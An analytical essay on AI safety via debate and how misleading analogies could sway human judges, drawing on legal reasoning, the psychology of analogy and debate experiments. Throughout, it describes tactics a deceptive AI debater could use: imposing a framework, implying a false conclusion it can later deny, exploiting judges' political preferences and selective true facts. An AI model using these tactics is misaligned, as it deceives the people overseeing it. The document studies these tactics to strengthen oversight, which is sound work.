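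*Donoghue v. Stevenson*, a British case from 1932, concerned a decomposed snail in a bottle of ginger beer. Few people would connect the case to cars, but a lawyer who knows accident law would do so almost immediately, because a buyer can't see into an opaque bottle or inspect the workings of a car. Similarly, to an American free-speech lawyer, Nazis who want to march resemble the civil rights demonstrators of the 1960s, because officials tried to keep both groups off the streets because of their views. Most other people would find the comparison offensive.

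Skill with analogies seems to depend on knowledge of the field. Schauer and Spellman found no evidence that anyone is an expert in analogy in general. In one study they cite, legal education had no statistically significant effect on students' verbal reasoning, which the researchers tested partly with analogies. Experts may even use analogies less than beginners, because they know the theory and can apply it directly.

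The defence of unstated principles therefore offers little help to the judge of an AI debate, who by design knows less than the debaters. To a layperson, comparing a snail to a car seems absurd and comparing a life jacket to an air bubble seems sensible, but only the first comparison is sound. Two lawyers can leave the principle unstated because both know it, but the judge of an AI debate needs the debater to state it. So Brewer's account suits AI debate better than Weinreb's, whichever describes courts more accurately.

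### Analogies and binding precedents

Schauer, in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, distinguishes following precedent from reasoning by analogy, though people often treat the first as a form of the second. Someone who uses an analogy picks one source from many because it helps them make the best decision now, whereas a precedent binds a judge even if the judge thinks the earlier decision was wrong.

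The steamboat case began as a choice between analogies and then became a precedent. In 1896 O'Brien had to decide whether the steamboat was more like an inn or a sleeping berth, and he chose the inn. After that, a lower court in New York that faced another stateroom theft had to follow his decision, and lawyers no longer had to argue that the boat was like an inn. A later New York opinion stated as settled law that a steamboat company with staterooms has the responsibility of an innkeeper, and added that the principle would cover any other property stolen from a stateroom.

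Distinguishing also matters more when a precedent is binding. A judge can ignore an ordinary analogy they find unconvincing, but a lower court that doesn't want to follow a binding case has to identify a difference between the cases and explain why it matters. A higher court may reject that explanation.

An analogy does not bind the judge of an AI debate the way a precedent can bind a court. A debater who insists that the judge must treat the ice like the swimmer is claiming a precedent's authority for a comparison that the debater chose.

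### Comparing cases by listed factors

In the 1980s Kevin Ashley, working with Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts, built HYPO, a program that generated legal arguments by comparing cases. The cases were trade secret disputes, in which one company accuses another of misusing confidential information. Ashley described each case by a fixed set of factors, each favouring one side. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the plaintiff took security measures and weaker if it told outsiders the secret.

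HYPO compared cases by the factors they share with the new dispute. If F(X) is the set of factors in case X, and T is the new dispute, then case A is more on point than case B when

F(B) ∩ F(T) ⊊ F(A) ∩ F(T),

which means that A shares every factor with T that B does, and at least one more. The program then produced an argument in three steps:

1. One side cites a case that its side won and that shares factors with the dispute.
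2. The other side distinguishes that case by pointing to factors that make the dispute weaker for the first side, and cites counterexamples that came out the other way.
3. The first side distinguishes the counterexamples.

Neither program that Ashley worked on dealt with innkeepers, but a few factors from *Adams* show how the method works:

| Factor | Inn | Steamboat | Sleeping berth |
|---|---|---|---|
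| The customer can lock the room | Yes | Yes | No |
| One business takes charge of the whole stay or journey | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staff can get at a sleeping customer's belongings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The customer sleeps aboard a vehicle | No | Yes | Yes |

The inn shares the first three factors with the steamboat, and the berth shares the last two. Neither set contains the other, so neither case is more on point. If the last factor is removed, the berth shares only staff access, which the inn also shares, so the inn becomes the closer case. The company would argue for keeping that factor and Adams for removing it. The method can't settle this dispute, because someone has to decide which factors matter before comparing the cases. That supports the sceptics, but the method still gives the two sides something specific to argue about, and nobody has to put a number on how similar the cases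 are.

CATO, which Vincent Aleven developed with Ashley in the 1990s to teach law students, added some of the missing reasons. It linked each factor to the broader legal issues that make it relevant, so that students could see how to emphasize or downplay a difference between cases. In one of its cases, a bar owner accused the Jack Daniel's distillery of using his secret recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. If he cites an earlier case that the plaintiff won, the distillery can reply that, unlike the defendant in that case, it never promised to keep the secret. The bar owner can answer that the distillery knew the recipe was confidential anyway. A promise matters partly because it shows that the defendant knew this, so the missing promise matters less than it first seemed.

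A misleading debater could emphasize or downplay differences in the same way, but the opponent could see the reasons and attack them. Trade secret law can have a fixed list of factors because courts have decided many similar disputes. For a new question about physics or software, the debaters would have to propose the list themselves, and a misleading debater could leave off the factor that matters, such as the displacement of the life jacket.

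### When politics affects which cases look alike

People who have the same facts may disagree about which cases are alike because they want different outcomes. Eileen Braman and Thomas Nelson tested this in *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning* (2007) with two experiments, the first on undergraduates and the second on undergraduates and law students. Participants read a mock newspaper article that described a discrimination lawsuit (the target case) and an earlier case cited as a precedent (the source). They then judged how analogous the two cases were.

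In both experiments, people were more likely to find the earlier case analogous if its outcome supported the policy they favoured in the new dispute. Both also provided evidence that this effect was strongest when the two cases were moderately similar. This makes sense if the facts limit how far people's wishes can affect their judgment. Almost everyone can see that two nearly identical cases are alike and that two unrelated cases aren't, but cases in between leave room for preference. Law students saw the cases somewhat differently from undergraduates, but legal training didn't appear to reduce the effect. In *Law, Politics, and Perception*, Braman later argued that judges' preferences influence their decisions, but that their belief in following accepted rules of legal analysis significantly limits this influence.

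The result may reflect more than bias. Dan Kahan and colleagues, in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), point out that the dispute involved a conflict between free speech and protection from discrimination, values that judges are legally expected to weigh. Someone who cares more about free speech than equality may properly see a free-speech precedent as closer to the new case than someone with the opposite priorities would. Kahan and colleagues also object to drawing conclusions about judges from experiments on students.

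The second objection matters less for AI debate than the first, since debate judges may have no legal training either. A judge's view of the value of free speech can properly affect which discrimination cases look alike, but political views should not affect a judge's answer to whether melting ice raises the water level. For factual questions with political consequences, such as whether a policy would reduce crime, the experiments suggest a way to exploit a judge. A debater who knows which answer the judge would like could support it with a source that is moderately similar to the target, and rely on the judge's preference to make the two seem more alike. This is an inference, since Braman and Nelson's participants judged legal similarity and had no debaters trying to persuade them.

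### What carries over to AI debate

Courts are protected against one of the main weaknesses of the life jacket analogy. Nobody in *Adams* could misstate the source cases, because courts had published their decisions about innkeepers and sleeping cars, and both sides could read them. The two sides disagreed only about which decision applied. In an AI debate, the debater may choose a source that nobody has ever checked, and may be wrong about what happens in it.

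Courts can also correct mistakes in ways a single debate can't. Adams's case went through a trial and a first appeal before it reached O'Brien, who had to publish his reasons and explain why *Carpenter* didn't apply. A debate judge who only picks a winner may never say which analogy was persuasive, so nobody can tell whether it was a bad one. Most of the benefits Sherwin describes come from many judges comparing many cases over a long time. Debate designers could keep a record of earlier debates, but it would be useful only if its verdicts were right.

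It is hard to say how often legal methods lead judges to the right answer, because in many disputes there is no right answer apart from the law that judges make. When the court in *Adams* held steamboat companies liable as innkeepers, it settled the law for New York, and there was no independent fact to check its decision against. Centuries of legal practice therefore don't show how accurately judges choose between analogies. Sunstein's reason for valuing analogy is also much weaker when there is a fact to get right, since two judges who agree about the water level for different reasons may both be wrong. It is stronger when the question is partly about norms, such as whether a contract allows an AI system to share a customer's data.

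O'Brien's order of argument is useful for either kind of question. He explained why the innkeeper's rule exists, checked that the reason applied to the steamboat, and then dealt with the rival case. A debater who argued about the ice in that order would first have to explain why the water in a pool rises when a swimmer takes off a life jacket.

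## Why people accept a misleading analogy

Few listeners would ask for that explanation. The life jacket comparison lets them work out for themselves what happens to the ice. Psychologists have studied this kind of reasoning for decades, mostly by having students read a passage alone and then answer questions about it. None of the experiments described below included an opponent who replied, so they show how people respond to an analogy that nobody challenges.

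### How people fill in the missing parts

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) gives the most influential account of analogy. In this account, people think of a situation as a set of objects with attributes and relations. An attribute describes one object, as in "the sun is yellow." A relation connects two or more, as in "the planet revolves around the sun." A higher-order relation connects other relations, as when the sun's pull causes the planet to revolve.

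To understand an analogy, people match each object in the source with an object in the target. They then carry over the relations and drop the attributes. If source objects b₁ and b₂ correspond to target objects t₁ and t₂, a relation R carries over as

R(b₁, b₂) → R(t₁, t₂),

while an attribute such as A(b₁) stays behind. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system concludes that electrons revolve around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

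People don't carry over every relation either. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom, because mass, unlike temperature, helps determine which body revolves around which. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations systematicity. In another of her examples, which compares heat to water, a listener may know that a pot of water has a lid on top and that water runs out of a punctured pot. The puncture is more natural to apply to a warm house in winter, because it causes the water to run out.

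When the source of an analogy contains a connected relation that the target lacks, people add that relation to the target. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls these additions candidate inferences. They make analogies useful for teaching because a learner can adopt a whole system of claims at once. They also let a debater lead the judge to a conclusion without stating it.

The life jacket analogy fits this account well. Once the judge matches the jacket with the bubble and the swimmer with the ice, they apply the causal chain about the swimmer to the ice. Only the last step, that the water level rises, is false. If systematicity works as Gentner describes, people should accept that step more easily at the end of the chain than on its own.

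In *Relations, Objects, and the Composition of Analogies*, Gentner and Kurtz report three studies in which people judged pairs of sentences that differed in how well their objects or their relations matched. Matching relations had the most influence on whether people accepted a pair as analogous. This should make judges less likely to accept a misleading analogy based only on a resemblance in appearance, but the life jacket analogy has matching relations too.

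After drawing an inference from an analogy, people can still reject it. According to Gentner's 2025 article, they may do so because the inference doesn't fit a consistent mapping, contradicts something they know about the target, or is irrelevant to their goal. Only the second check compares the inference with the facts, and it requires relevant knowledge of the target. A physicist would notice that "the water rises" contradicts what happens when floating ice melts, but a judge who doesn't know what happens can't make that comparison.

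### True facts that change the comparison

Before the 1991 Gulf War, supporters of military action compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and opponents warned of another Vietnam. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) asked students to assume that the Hitler comparison was right and to match the people and countries in the Gulf War with those in the Second World War.

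In an analogy between the Gulf War and the Second World War, President Bush could be Churchill, who led the early resistance to Hitler, or Roosevelt, who was also president of the United States. In their first experiment, Spellman and Holyoak surveyed students in the two days after the Gulf War began. They focused on the 42 who knew the main participants in the Second World War and gave usable answers. Twenty-one matched Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with itself, and 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. Only eight matched Bush with the leader of one country and the United States with a different country.

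The choice also affected other matches. Among students who gave an answer for Saudi Arabia, half of those who had matched the United States with itself chose Britain, while none of those who had matched the United States with Britain did. Once people accept one match, they tend to choose others that fit it, so the first match a debater proposes can affect many later ones.

In the second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War. All four were accurate but selective. One described how Churchill inspired the British and noted that the United States stayed out of the war until Japan bombed it. Another described how Roosevelt wanted to enter the war and supplied the Allies with arms. Some students gave one of the two consistent answers, either Churchill and Britain or Roosevelt and the United States. Among them, 11 of the 13 who had read the Churchill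 history chose Churchill and Britain, and 11 of the 12 who had read the Roosevelt history chose Roosevelt and the United States.

The other two histories were written to pair a leader with the wrong country, for example by emphasizing Roosevelt personally but playing down America's part as a nation. This mostly failed, as about 86% of the students who gave a single answer for both Bush and the United States still matched them to a leader and that leader's own country. A debater can therefore influence a mapping by choosing what to mention, but can't easily impose an inconsistent one.

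A judge who checked every sentence of the histories in this experiment would have found nothing false. The histories worked much like the real but unrepresentative pixels that the lying debater revealed in Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. However, Spellman and Holyoak measured which people and countries the students matched, not whether the students changed their minds about the Gulf War, so their experiment does not show that selective facts about a source would change a judge's verdict.

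### Likenesses that shouldn't matter

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant similarities could affect decisions. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated hypothetical players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position, so their experience didn't prevent the mistake, at least in these small groups.

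Gilovich asked 42 political science students how the United States should respond to an invented international crisis. Some read details that recalled the years before the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and an official briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read that the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. These details had no bearing on what the United States should do, but students who read the first version recommended more forceful intervention.

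This seems to conflict with Gentner and Kurtz's finding that people judge analogies mainly by their relations. The likely explanation is that surface similarity matters most earlier, when people search their memory for a comparable case. Once they have one in mind, they are fairly good at ignoring superficial likenesses and comparing causes. Spellman and Holyoak review several experiments that support this distinction. Gilovich's students had to think of Munich or Vietnam themselves, and the boxcars and boats affected which one came to mind.

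Gentner's 2025 article describes a later test by Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino, who asked people to write persuasive analogies for new scenarios. The scenarios had the same underlying structure as events in popular films the participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When a scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when it didn't.

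In a debate, the debater names the source of the analogy, so the judge doesn't have to recall one, which is the stage where surface similarity usually does the most harm. But the judge still has to search memory for counterexamples. The pair of logs tied together in a pond would expose the mistake in the life jacket analogy, but someone thinking about melting ice is more likely to remember a cold drink than two logs. A judge may therefore compare the ice and the swimmer sensibly and still not think of the case that refutes the argument.

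Surface similarity isn't always a bad guide. Gentner points out that in everyday life, things that look alike often work alike too.

### Remembering claims that nobody made

People may also forget which claims they read and which they inferred. Blanchette and Dunbar (1999), in *Memory for Analogies and Analogical Inferences*, gave 48 students a text about either legalising marijuana or using public money to build sports stadiums. Half the texts ended with an analogy. The marijuana text described Prohibition, when Americans kept drinking illegally and criminal organisations took over the production and sale of alcohol. The stadium text described an ice storm in Quebec, when some sellers raised generator prices because people badly needed power.

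One sentence told readers they could compare the two situations. The text never stated the conclusions they might draw, such as that banning marijuana puts criminals in charge of making and selling it. A week later, 44 of the students came back and wrote down everything they could remember from the text. Blanchette and Dunbar counted how many included a claim that followed from the analogy but wasn't in the text.

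| | Text with an analogy | Text without one |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 57% | 24% |
| Students who read about three pages | 75% | 25% |
| Students who read one paragraph | 36% | 20% |

The last column matters because students might already have known that criminals sell marijuana. The analogy roughly doubled the number who misremembered such a claim as part of the text. It didn't significantly change how many facts they remembered overall, so better memory alone doesn't explain the difference.

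After the long text, only 2 of 12 students mentioned the analogy, compared with 7 of 11 after the short text. Many readers of the long text remembered the conclusion but not where it came from. Blanchette and Dunbar conclude that people need enough information about the target before an analogy can alter their memory in this way. The evidence for that is weak. Each group had only about a dozen people, and the short text produced a smaller difference in the same direction, so chance could easily account for the gap between the two text lengths.

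Blanchette and Dunbar (2002), in *Representational Change and Analogy*, followed this up with four experiments that tested recognition instead of recall. Participants read about a target and then about a possible source. Later they had to pick out the sentences they had read from a list. People who had read the source wrongly recognised sentences that they had not read but that followed from the analogy. This happened after different delays, with an unfamiliar target, and when the source and target shared few superficial features. Reading times suggested that people drew the inferences while reading about the source, not during the test.

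Disagreeing with the conclusion doesn't seem to prevent the error. In another experiment, people read a passage about the position of gay people in society, and half also read an analogy with the historical persecution of left-handers. Those who read the analogy were more likely to misremember its implications as statements from the passage, whatever their prior attitudes. People with more positive attitudes towards gay people found the analogy more sound, so readers could evidently doubt an analogy and still remember its conclusions as part of the text.

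People can fill gaps this way even when nobody tells them that two stories are related. Twenty students read a set of short stories, some of which resembled earlier ones but left out an important fact. In one, a wealthy man died mysteriously and his nephew caught a flight. The students could take the nephew to be fleeing or coming to the funeral, depending on which version of an earlier story they had read. They later said the text had stated a fact 72.5% of the time when the fact matched their earlier story, and 25% of the time when it didn't. Most said they had understood each story without referring to the others.

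These results matter for debate because an opponent can't quote a claim that the debater never made. The misleading debater could shorten the life jacket analogy, again an invented example, to this:

> The bubble holds up the ice the way a life jacket holds up a swimmer, and everyone knows the swimmer sinks when the jacket comes off.

That argument doesn't mention the water level. The judge may infer that the water rises and later remember that the debater explained why. If the opponent attacks the inference, the debater can truthfully deny having made it. The opponent then has to use part of a short reply to state the misleading debater's argument, and may be the first in the debate to state the false conclusion.

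The problem may be smaller for a judge who can reread the transcript and check what each debater wrote, which Blanchette and Dunbar's students could not do. A person can also misremember a claim without being convinced by it. The 1999 experiment measured students' opinions on marijuana and stadiums right after they had read the texts, and found no significant difference between those who had seen an analogy and those who hadn't. With 44 people, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

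The effect occurred even with the longer marijuana and stadium texts, which included arguments for both sides. But nobody challenged the analogy, and the experiment didn't test whether a correction would remove the inference from memory.

### When the analogy is a single word

A metaphor can suggest an analogy without describing the source. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city. There were two versions with the same statistics, but one called crime a wild beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city. About three quarters of those who read the beast version suggested tougher enforcement, compared with a little over half of those who read the virus version. Most people said the statistics had influenced them, and hardly any mentioned the metaphor.

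Structure mapping offers an explanation. People hunt or cage a dangerous animal, so comparing crime to one makes them think of police and prisons. Comparing crime to an infection makes them think of poverty and schools, because they look for an infection's source and try to stop it spreading. In later work, one group matched policies to metaphors directly. Their answers predicted which policies a second group chose after reading the metaphors in a report, but a measure of how closely the words are associated in ordinary language did not. This suggests that people were reasoning from the comparison, though perhaps without noticing.

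In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues tried to reproduce the result in four experiments that included a version of the crime report with no metaphor, and found no effect of the metaphors on people's choices. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that public opinion about the policies had shifted since their first studies. They revised the list of policies and found the effect again. Both sides may be right about their own data, but an effect that depends on the exact list of policies is a weak basis for predicting what a debate judge will do.

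In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard combined earlier experiments and found that metaphorical messages were, on average, slightly more persuasive than literal ones, with a correlation of 0.07. If half of all readers agreed with a message overall, that correlation would mean about 53.5% agreed after the metaphorical version and 46.5% after the literal one. The correlation rose to 0.42 under the most favourable conditions, when a message used a single new metaphor early on and the audience was familiar with the subject it described.

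An AI debater's metaphors could have a larger effect than the average across these experiments. In most studies, the researchers wrote one or two metaphors and tested them without refining them, whereas a debater in training could try thousands and keep the ones that worked. But metaphors worked best with familiar targets, and the judge in a debate often knows little about the target, which could make the effect smaller. Both points are guesses, because the experiments didn't test AI debate.

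### Does vividness persuade?

The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the evidence in 1982 and found little support for the common assumption that vividness makes an argument persuasive. Most experiments that compared concrete with dull language, or added pictures, found no difference in people's judgments. Case histories often influenced people more than statistics did, but a story about one person differs from a table of figures in many ways besides vividness.

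Taylor and Thompson suggested that vividness might matter when vivid and dull information compete for attention. Many of the experiments they reviewed showed each person a single message, with nothing competing for attention. A debate always puts two arguments side by side, so a vivid analogy from one debater might draw attention away from the other's dry explanation. This is some reason to expect vividness to have a larger effect in debate, but it is still a hypothesis about attention rather than a finding about debates.

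Later experiments found that vividness can help or hurt persuasion. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly reported in 1993 that vivid details could make a message less persuasive, apparently because they made its main point harder to follow. In 2011 Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues found that vividness helped when only the central claim was vivid, but not when the surrounding details were vivid too. A misleading debater who described the swimmer's terror and the colour of the jacket might therefore be less persuasive than one who only described the swimmer sinking.

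It is easy to confuse vividness with other qualities that often come with it. An analogy may be easy to understand because its source is familiar, and it may have a good structural fit because its relations match those of the target. The following invented versions of the argument about the ice vary these qualities:

| Source | Vivid? | Easy to understand? | Do its relations match the ice and its bubble? |
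|---|---|---|---|
| A life jacket holds up a swimmer | Somewhat | Yes | Mostly |
| A bright orange life jacket keeps a gasping swimmer above the waves | Very | Yes | Mostly |
| A sealed chamber holds up an oceanographic float | Not very | Only for some people | Mostly |
| A cork holds back champagne until it flies out and the wine foams over | Very | Yes | No |

If vividness made an analogy persuasive, the champagne comparison should persuade as well as the orange life jacket. Structure mapping predicts that it won't, because the bubble doesn't hold anything back the way a cork holds back liquid under pressure. The oceanographic float tests whether people need to know the source well to be persuaded. Most experiments on metaphor and vividness don't separate vividness, shared structure and familiarity, so any of the three could explain why an analogy in them persuades.

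An analogy may also influence people through the feelings its source evokes. Comparing Saddam Hussein to Hitler suggests a course of action and also makes him more frightening. Researchers who studied political analogies proposed that passing on emotion may be an important part of how such analogies persuade. The example of a swimmer who loses a life jacket may also cause some alarm, but that alarm probably doesn't help convince anyone that the water rises.

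### Analogies compared with plain facts

*Boosting Analogical Arguments* (Bohan and Keane, 2005) provides some of the strongest evidence that people are not easily won over by analogies. Bohan and Keane first asked 15 students to write short arguments to convince someone of claims such as "e-books will replace most printed books." Only 17 of the students' 632 arguments were analogies.

Bohan and Keane then turned some of the factual arguments into analogies. One factual argument was that e-books are more accessible to an internet audience than paper books. The matching analogy was that e-books are like MP3s, which are more accessible than CDs. People rated how convincing the arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7, and the factual arguments averaged 4.10 and the analogies 3.58. The difference was larger for good arguments (4.66 versus 3.81) and too small to be reliable for bad ones.

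A second experiment tested whether analogies do better when they are simple. One argument was that medical advances could allow doctors to reconnect a severed spinal cord. The analogical version compared the spinal cord to a fibre-optic cable, which engineers can already reconnect. The 120 participants again preferred the factual arguments, by 4.55 to 4.12, and the analogies did no better with one supporting point than with three.

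Participants were supposed to rate each argument regardless of whether they agreed with its conclusion. Bohan and Keane think participants largely managed this, but ratings and agreement correlated at 0.42, which is too large to ignore. People may have rated arguments more highly because they liked the conclusion, or agreed with the conclusion because the argument was good.

In their earlier studies, people who had to write out how the source and target corresponded rated the analogies as more convincing, although still no more convincing than the factual arguments. Writing out this mapping is the first step of the procedure described earlier for testing an analogy. A judge who stops there may be more impressed by a false analogy, because its parts can correspond neatly, as the life jacket and the bubble do.

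Despite these ratings, an analogy that is slightly less convincing at first may be the better choice for a misleading debater if it is harder to refute. Each factual argument in the experiments made its point about the target directly, and no opponent could show that it was false. In a debate about the ice, however, the direct claim is that the ice and its bubble displace more water after melting than before, and a truthful debater can refute it with a short calculation.

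## Whether misleading arguments win in debates before human judges

That calculation only helps if the judge follows it and gives it more weight than the picture of a sinking swimmer. Since 2019 several teams have studied how well human judges find the right answer after hearing both sides, first with people as debaters and then with AI models. None compared debates with and without analogies, so their results are direct evidence about misleading arguments in general, and any conclusions about analogies have to be inferred from them.

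### Debaters who chose the framework

The physics debates that OpenAI ran in 2019, including the one about the floating ice cube, went badly at first. Barnes and colleagues had the debaters take turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and planned to have large numbers of online workers judge the transcripts. They worried that the workers would rush, so they switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

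Misleading debaters often controlled the direction of the debate. They ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or answered with questions of their own. In one debate about ice, the truthful debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The misleading debater asked what "varying" meant, then demanded an explanation of something else. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered.

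Some misleading debaters also controlled how the judge thought about the problem. They broke it down in the wrong way, then made individually true claims that led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. Truthful debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such a case than when they built their own. An analogy is a convenient way to impose a framework like this. The life jacket example does so by keeping the judge's attention on the swimmer.

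Barnes and colleagues showed how a misleading debater can win, but not how often. They were looking for failures they could fix, worked mostly with a small internal group, and gave no accuracy figures.

### Hidden stories and certified quotes

Later teams mostly tested debate on reading comprehension instead of physics. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried one-turn debates, then two-turn debates, on hard questions about long texts. According to Carro and colleagues, these short debates did not make judges more accurate.

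Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with longer debates and a text that only the debaters could read. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories, so judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the website highlighted genuine quotes. After each round, the judge could ask questions and either stop or accept a small penalty for another round. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

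Michael and colleagues then looked for the causes of the wrong verdicts in the debates, of which there were about 24. A verdict could have more than one cause. In 46% of them, the truthful debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the truthful side. The misleading debater had played on a false intuition in 29%, or about seven debates. Rhetoric and style had persuaded the judge in only 8%, or about two.

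Misleading analogies may do more harm than that last figure might suggest. The life jacket analogy, for example, contains hardly any rhetoric. It makes a false conclusion feel like common sense, so a verdict based on it would fall under false intuitions. The categories don't record whether a debater used an analogy, so analogies may have decided some of those seven debates or none of them.

In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after one round. Both debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing the other's, so in these debates neither could respond to the other's arguments, including any misleading analogies.

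*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and the same kind of story. Each debater had three turns of up to 150 words, and software marked a quote as verified only if it matched the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. In tests with AI judges, choosing the most persuasive arguments made verdicts more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

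Questions like these favor a truthful debater. Both teams kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so the story supports the right answer and the truthful debater can usually find sentences to prove it. The judge can trust these quotes without trusting either debater. A misleading debater can quote selectively, but the opponent can then quote what was left out.

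Quotes probably didn't settle every debate, because Michael and colleagues avoided questions that one or two sentences could answer, and debaters revealed only about 3.5% of a story on average. Still, quotes may have helped judges. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, it quoted less than half as much new text per round, and debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. But GPT-4 was also worse at answering its opponent, which could explain the result just as well.

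In a debate about the ice cube, the debaters have no hidden text to quote. The truthful debater could cite a physics textbook on floating objects, but the judge would still have to work out how the rule applies to a swimmer and a life jacket. This may be one reason the physics debates went much worse than the debates about stories, although the rules and debaters also differed.

### Contested claims and unfamiliar science

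Judges in the story experiments had no opinion to defend. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead chose 68 judges with existing views about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued both sides and could cite reference sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

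In consultancies, where an adviser argues without an opponent, only 49% of judges who started with the right answer kept it when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%). Sceptical judges changed their answers in about the same pattern in both.

Rahman and colleagues also had two AI models look for persuasion strategies in the arguments, and counted a strategy only if both models found it. The most common was presenting conflicting evidence, which appeared in 67% of debates. Appeals to critical thinking and alternative explanations each appeared in about a quarter, and pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies in 7% to 8%. Stories, rapport and appeals to empathy were rare.

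Analogy is not among the nine strategies that Rahman and colleagues discuss. A model that came across the life jacket analogy might have counted it as an alternative explanation or not counted it at all, so the figures can't show how often the debaters used analogies. The figures also measure only how often a strategy appeared, not whether it won.

Carro and colleagues chose topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). They recruited 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about their topic. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. People who judged alone were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. In another group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

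The rise of 16 points probably overstates the debates' effect. Every other group started near 50%, so the debate group may have started low by chance, and people who do badly by chance tend to do better when they answer again. The percentages also imply that 53 of 92 people answered correctly after the debates, which isn't clearly better than guessing. But two more groups read debates before discussing them with others. Across all three groups, accuracy before any discussion rose from about 48% to 59%. This gain of about ten points is more believable than 16, and with over 300 people it is unlikely to be luck.

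Carro and colleagues then combined the verdicts of people who had judged the same kind of debate. When they weighted votes by confidence, the group answer was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%. These results reuse the same people's verdicts, so they don't separately confirm that debate works. People who talked the debate over with each other went from 63.0% to 62.2%, so discussion didn't help. Voting corrects errors that differ from judge to judge, but it would have confirmed the mistake if most judges had fallen for the same analogy.

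| Questions | Debaters | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Hidden stories | AI | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims | AI | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | AI | 41% | 49% | 58% |

In the last two rows, the "before" figure is for the people who then read a debate. Judges did best where debaters could quote from a hidden text, but the rows also differ in questions, judges and debate length, so the table can't show that quoting caused the better results.

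### Changing only the rhetoric

Comparing debate with consultancy shows whether an opponent helps, but not what happens when one debater argues more misleadingly and everything else stays the same. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing that in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

The debates were about four short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the scene, made its accusation, and then replied to the other side. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent new ones, and the judges read only the debate.

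In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a party. Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in thick carpet, stole it. Colonel Barrow is an innocent suspect who wears a baggy suit with large pockets. The dents are evidence of who went into the bedroom, while the pockets only show that the colonel could have hidden the necklace.

Liu and colleagues produced one plain debate for each story. They then had an AI model rewrite one side's accusation and reply using one of four techniques: returning repeatedly to a fact from the opening (anchoring), committing a logical fallacy, using legal and forensic jargon, or adding another reason to make the argument longer (verbosity). They applied each technique to the truthful side in some debates and to the misleading side in others, with two versions of each. With the four plain debates, this made 68. Each of 369 people judged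 one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they found the culprit.

| Technique | Shift towards the altered side, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined effect is statistically significant, but none of the four techniques has a significant effect on its own. Only 72 to 76 people judged each technique, so the experiment can't show which techniques work or whether some work better than others. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but it is also the hardest to call a bias, because the longer argument contained another reason and more facts from the story, and a sensible judge may well give weight to those.

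The 8.6 points come from the win rates of the side that spoke first. That side won 66.9% of the time when its own argument was altered and 49.7% of the time when its opponent's was. The gap is 17.2 points, and half of that is the average effect of altering one side.

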